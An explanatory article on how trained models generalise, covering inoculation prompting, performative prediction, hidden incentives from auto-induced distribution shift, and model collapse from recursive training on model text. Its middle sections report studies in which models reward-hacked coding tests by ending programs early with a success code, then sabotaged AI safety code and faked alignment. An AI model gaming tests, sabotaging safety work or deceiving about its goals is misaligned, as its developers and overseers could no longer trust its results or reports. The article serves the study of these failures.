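The reward model learned from a finite set of human judgements, so it has to generalise to score a new response. Suppose that in every comparison the correct answer was also the longer one. A reward model that measures length and one that measures correctness would fit the comparisons equally well. When the correct answer is the shorter one, the two models rank the answers differently, just as the two rules for CoinRun give different results once the coin has moved. People can then compare some short answers and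 add those comparisons to the data, which helps with those cases but doesn't settle others.

Comparisons also leave part of the score undetermined on familiar prompts. In a common method, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding 10 to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing in the training data. A lower average score on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that a policy is doing worse there than it did in training, which is what the questioner on LessWrong wanted to measure.

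Sometimes the available judgements aren't the ones people care about. In a comment on Turner's post, a reader suggests training a second network to predict how people would rate a novel, then using its predictions as the loss for the network that writes. Another reader replies that people might need years of reflection to judge whether a novel is great. A network trained on quick ratings would still score every manuscript, but it would be predicting people's quick ratings rather than their judgement after years of reflection.

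### The same reward in a different context

Even complete scores in training don't determine how a model generalises, because the same response can teach the model different things depending on the prompt that came before.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on responses that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. In one version, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." to every training example and left it out at test time. The resulting model answered in English, in capital letters. Only the description of the situation differed from ordinary fine-tuning; the recorded responses and the loss formula were the same.

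The loss on a single token suggests why. Suppose that, without the instruction, the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.61 nats, and the push on the word's logit is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 nats and the push to 0.10. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, but it still has to learn the capitals. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

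Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently used the same name for the technique. In one of their four experiments, they fine-tuned models on code that passes the given test cases but fails on other inputs, and changed the prompts to ask for such code. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the useful skills. Instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning also reduced it more afterwards, as the explanation based on surprise predicts.

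In supervised fine-tuning, the added instruction changes the size of the loss, so the scores aren't identical. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) comes closer to a comparison with equal scores. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, mostly through synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because cheating was possible in them. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

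The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in situations that the coding rewards didn't cover. When the researchers asked it to work on a code base for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in 50% of responses, pretending to be aligned while hiding other aims. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

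The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning after adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The line presented cheating as acceptable, for example by asking the model to cheat whenever it could because this would help the developers understand their environments. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75 to 90% lower. A successful cheat earned the same reward with or without the line.

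One plausible reading is that cheating against the developers' wishes is evidence of a generally untrustworthy character, while cheating on request is evidence of following instructions. As with the quiz file and its two possible sources, the same recorded behaviour fits either character, and the system prompt makes one a better explanation. The experiment doesn't directly show that the model represents these characters, and its setup made cheating unusually easy to learn. But it does show that a complete list of outputs and rewards isn't enough to predict what a model will do in a new situation. We also need the text that came before each output and some knowledge of what the model had already learned to associate with it.

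## What happens when model outputs enter later training data?

A corpus is fixed during a training run, so the model's outputs can't change it. But between runs, people publish text that models wrote, and developers collect it and train the next model on it.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The researchers ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers routinely use for training, and corrected for the programs' errors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6% for the most widely linked domains and 27.5% for the least linked. The estimate counts pages that a model only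 edited the same as pages it wrote in full, and developers filter what they collect, so the share in a training corpus may be quite different.

Developers also add model outputs to training data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models rephrased web pages into pretraining text, producing 10.5 million documents in one configuration. Developers can also fine-tune on logged conversations, such as those in WildChat, a dataset of user requests and assistant responses. In longer conversations, the user's later messages also depend on the model's earlier responses. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital and the user replies "No, it's Canberra", the log contains that correction only because the model made the mistake.

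### Data that depends on the model

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize predictions that change what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data distribution that results from using the model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on data from D(θ), so θ affects both the predictions and the data used to score them.

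A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induces. Retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that the model itself induces.

Suppose developers rebuild the quiz file for every training run. People write 80% of the lines about Australia and name Canberra in 70% of them. The current model writes the other 20% and names Canberra with probability q. The share of all these lines that name Canberra is

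s(q) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2q = 0.56 + 0.2q

Training with cross-entropy sets the next model's q to this share. If the first model has q = 0.9, the next three have q = 0.74, 0.708 and 0.702, approaching the stable value of 0.7. The table gives each model's loss on the corpus that contains its outputs.

| Model's probability of "Canberra", q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lines naming Canberra, s(q) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
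| Loss on those lines, in nats | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.611 | 0.677 |

The optimal q is about 0.75. A model with this q overestimates how often the lines name Canberra, but the lines it generates make the corpus more uniform and so easier to predict, which more than offsets the error.

Here the human lines hold the stable value at 0.7, but the stable value can also move when people react to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a version with numbers filled in, an event has a probability of 0.7 if the model predicts 0.5, and every extra 0.1 in the prediction raises that probability by 0.02. Retraining with squared error settles at a prediction of 0.75, which matches the event's probability at that point. The optimal prediction is 0.83, with an expected squared error of 0.183 compared with 0.188 at the stable point, even though the event then has a probability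 of only 0.77.

Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the data was unaffected by the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the more general point that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Without the last condition, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The losses of neural networks aren't strongly convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee for language models. *Outside the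 Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that, for some strengths of feedback, retraining converges to the worst model, the one with the highest performative risk.

### Does training reward the influence?

A model can influence its later data without training rewarding it for doing so. Take the quiz model at q = 0.75. With the corpus held fixed, increasing q changes the loss at a rate of

(q − s) / (q(1 − q)) = 0.04 / 0.1875 = +0.21

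so training lowers q. Increasing q also changes the corpus, and this affects the loss at a rate of

0.2 × (ln(1 − q) − ln q) = −0.22

The two rates nearly cancel, so the optimum is close to 0.75. Ordinary gradient descent computes only the +0.21, because changing the model can't change the lines already in the batch. It moves the model to the stable point without accounting for how the model could make the next corpus easier.

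Choosing between finished models can give that credit. Suppose a developer has one model with q = 0.7 and another with q = 0.75. Each writes 20% of a separate later corpus, and the developer keeps the model with the lower loss on its own corpus. That is the model at 0.75, with a loss of 0.606 nats against 0.611. If both models instead contribute equally to a single shared corpus, 70.5% of the lines name Canberra, and the developer keeps the model at 0.7, with a loss of 0.607 against 0.612. Both models now benefit from the more uniform text, so the choice depends only on their accuracy.

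Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this difference experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it would not.

In one supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second varies less at the next step and is easier to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not make use of this effect. Another version of the test kept the same loss formula but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes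 settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often predicted the first number less accurately, which made the second easier to predict.

Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward counted and the agent should always defect. Ordinary policy-gradient training produced defectors, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

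Such behaviour can arise even without selection. A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, with the same discount factor and no population. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it gets high rewards when it cooperates and may credit them to the current move rather than the previous one. A designer therefore can't rule out such behaviour just by leaving future rewards out of the formula.

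Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This works for the same reason as the shared quiz corpus. In both tests it reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a simulated news service, showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected who kept using the service. Population-based training made the service's recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster than ordinary training did. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how easily a real recommender could change its users. The results do show that the choice of training algorithm can determine whether a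 learner exploits such an effect when one exists.

For language models, the public web resembles the shared corpus. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines how models unintentionally learn from one another's text. A developer whose model made the web more predictable would also help its competitors. A company comes much closer to population-based training if it gives each version of its model separate users for weeks, then compares how well each version predicts its own users.

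### Would a predictive model act on the world?

Some writers on AI alignment expect predictive models to start shaping the world as feedback becomes faster. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain reduces prediction error both by revising its expectations and by acting to make the world match them. A language model's outputs already affect the text that later models read, but slowly, because models are trained only occasionally and on old data. Continual training or live access to the web would speed up this feedback. Training could then lower the loss by changing the world as well as by improving predictions.

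One example is a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from conversations with the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model arrives at the same explanation, training reinforces it. The argument doesn't require the model to have goals.

The usual reply, from Janus, is that a model never influences its prompts during training, so training can't select for control over them. Defenders of the argument respond that recommender systems have a similarly short-sighted objective but could still gain from making their users more predictable.

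The reply is correct about gradient descent on a fixed corpus. In the example, the next run rewards a model for predicting the explanation, regardless of who first wrote it, and would equally reinforce a rival explanation from a textbook if it were as common. But the people who copy the text can still select which explanations spread. Suppose models give two explanations equally often, and people republish one three times as often as the other. If the next corpus contains only the republished text, a model that matches its frequencies gives the popular explanation 75% of the time. This rises to 90% after a second round and 96% after a third.

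The explanation spread because people preferred it and cross-entropy training preserved the result, though no gradient rewarded any model for spreading it. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes such a loop, in which people or institutions select which model text persists, and that text becomes future training data. Text that is easy to copy or pleasant to read could spread this way whether or not it is true. Faster retraining would speed this up. But a model would learn to act in order to reduce its own error only if something also credited it with the later reduction, as population-based training did for Krueger and colleagues' learners.

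### Repeated training on model text

Most research on model text in training data is about quality. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training set. Rare content disappears first, and later the models converge on a narrow range of outputs that looks little like the original text.

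Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on encyclopedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and the next model trained on those continuations. This process continued for nine generations. The model trained on human text had a perplexity of 34, where lower is better. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by writing about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

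Chance alone can cause such losses. If a model gives an answer 1% of the time and generates 100 lines of training data for its successor, the answer is missing from all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor that matches these lines exactly will never produce the answer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time a chain of models takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the word's count in the original corpus.

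The quiz example also suggests why human text helps. If a share m of each new corpus comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, only a fraction m of any error in q carries over to the next round. At m = 1, every value of q is stable, so nothing corrects a chance error, and q drifts until it reaches 0 or 1. At lower shares, the accumulated error levels off at 1/√(1 − m²) times the typical error from a single round, if that error stays about the same size:

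| Share of model text, m | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error, relative to one round | 1.02 | 1.15 | 2.29 | 7.09 | no limit until q reaches 0 or 1 |

At m = 90%, a 95% confidence interval that allowed only for the latest round's sampling error would contain the stable value about 61% of the time. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives corrections for errors inherited from earlier rounds. The researchers tested these corrections on systems including a language-model router, which determines the responses sampled for its own later training. They found that ignoring inherited errors can make confidence intervals much too narrow, even after repeated retraining.

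Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that human text can prevent or reduce collapse, but they disagree on how much is enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data helps for linear models, softmax classifiers and several other kinds of model. *Technohybridism* cites a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if model text accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed proportions of human text are insufficient and that more is needed than earlier work implied. The table shows how both views could hold in a simple case, since even 1% human text stops the endless drift but leaves an error seven times as large.

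Besides the proportion of generated text, the method of generating it also matters, according to evidence noted in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026). Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably removes rare text faster than ordinary sampling. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from small models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), for example, used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and left open whether its patterns hold in larger models.

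Developers can also change the loss. *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores tokens the model already gives a high probability, on the reasoning that these are more likely to be machine-written. Models trained this way could take in over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

According to earlier work reviewed in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), model text can even be an advantage if it is carefully selected. In the quiz, a curator with an atlas could keep only the model's correct lines about Australia and have the model write more until correct lines again filled 20% of the corpus. Canberra's share would then be 0.56 + 0.2 = 0.76, and later models would stay there instead of returning to the human writers' 0.7.
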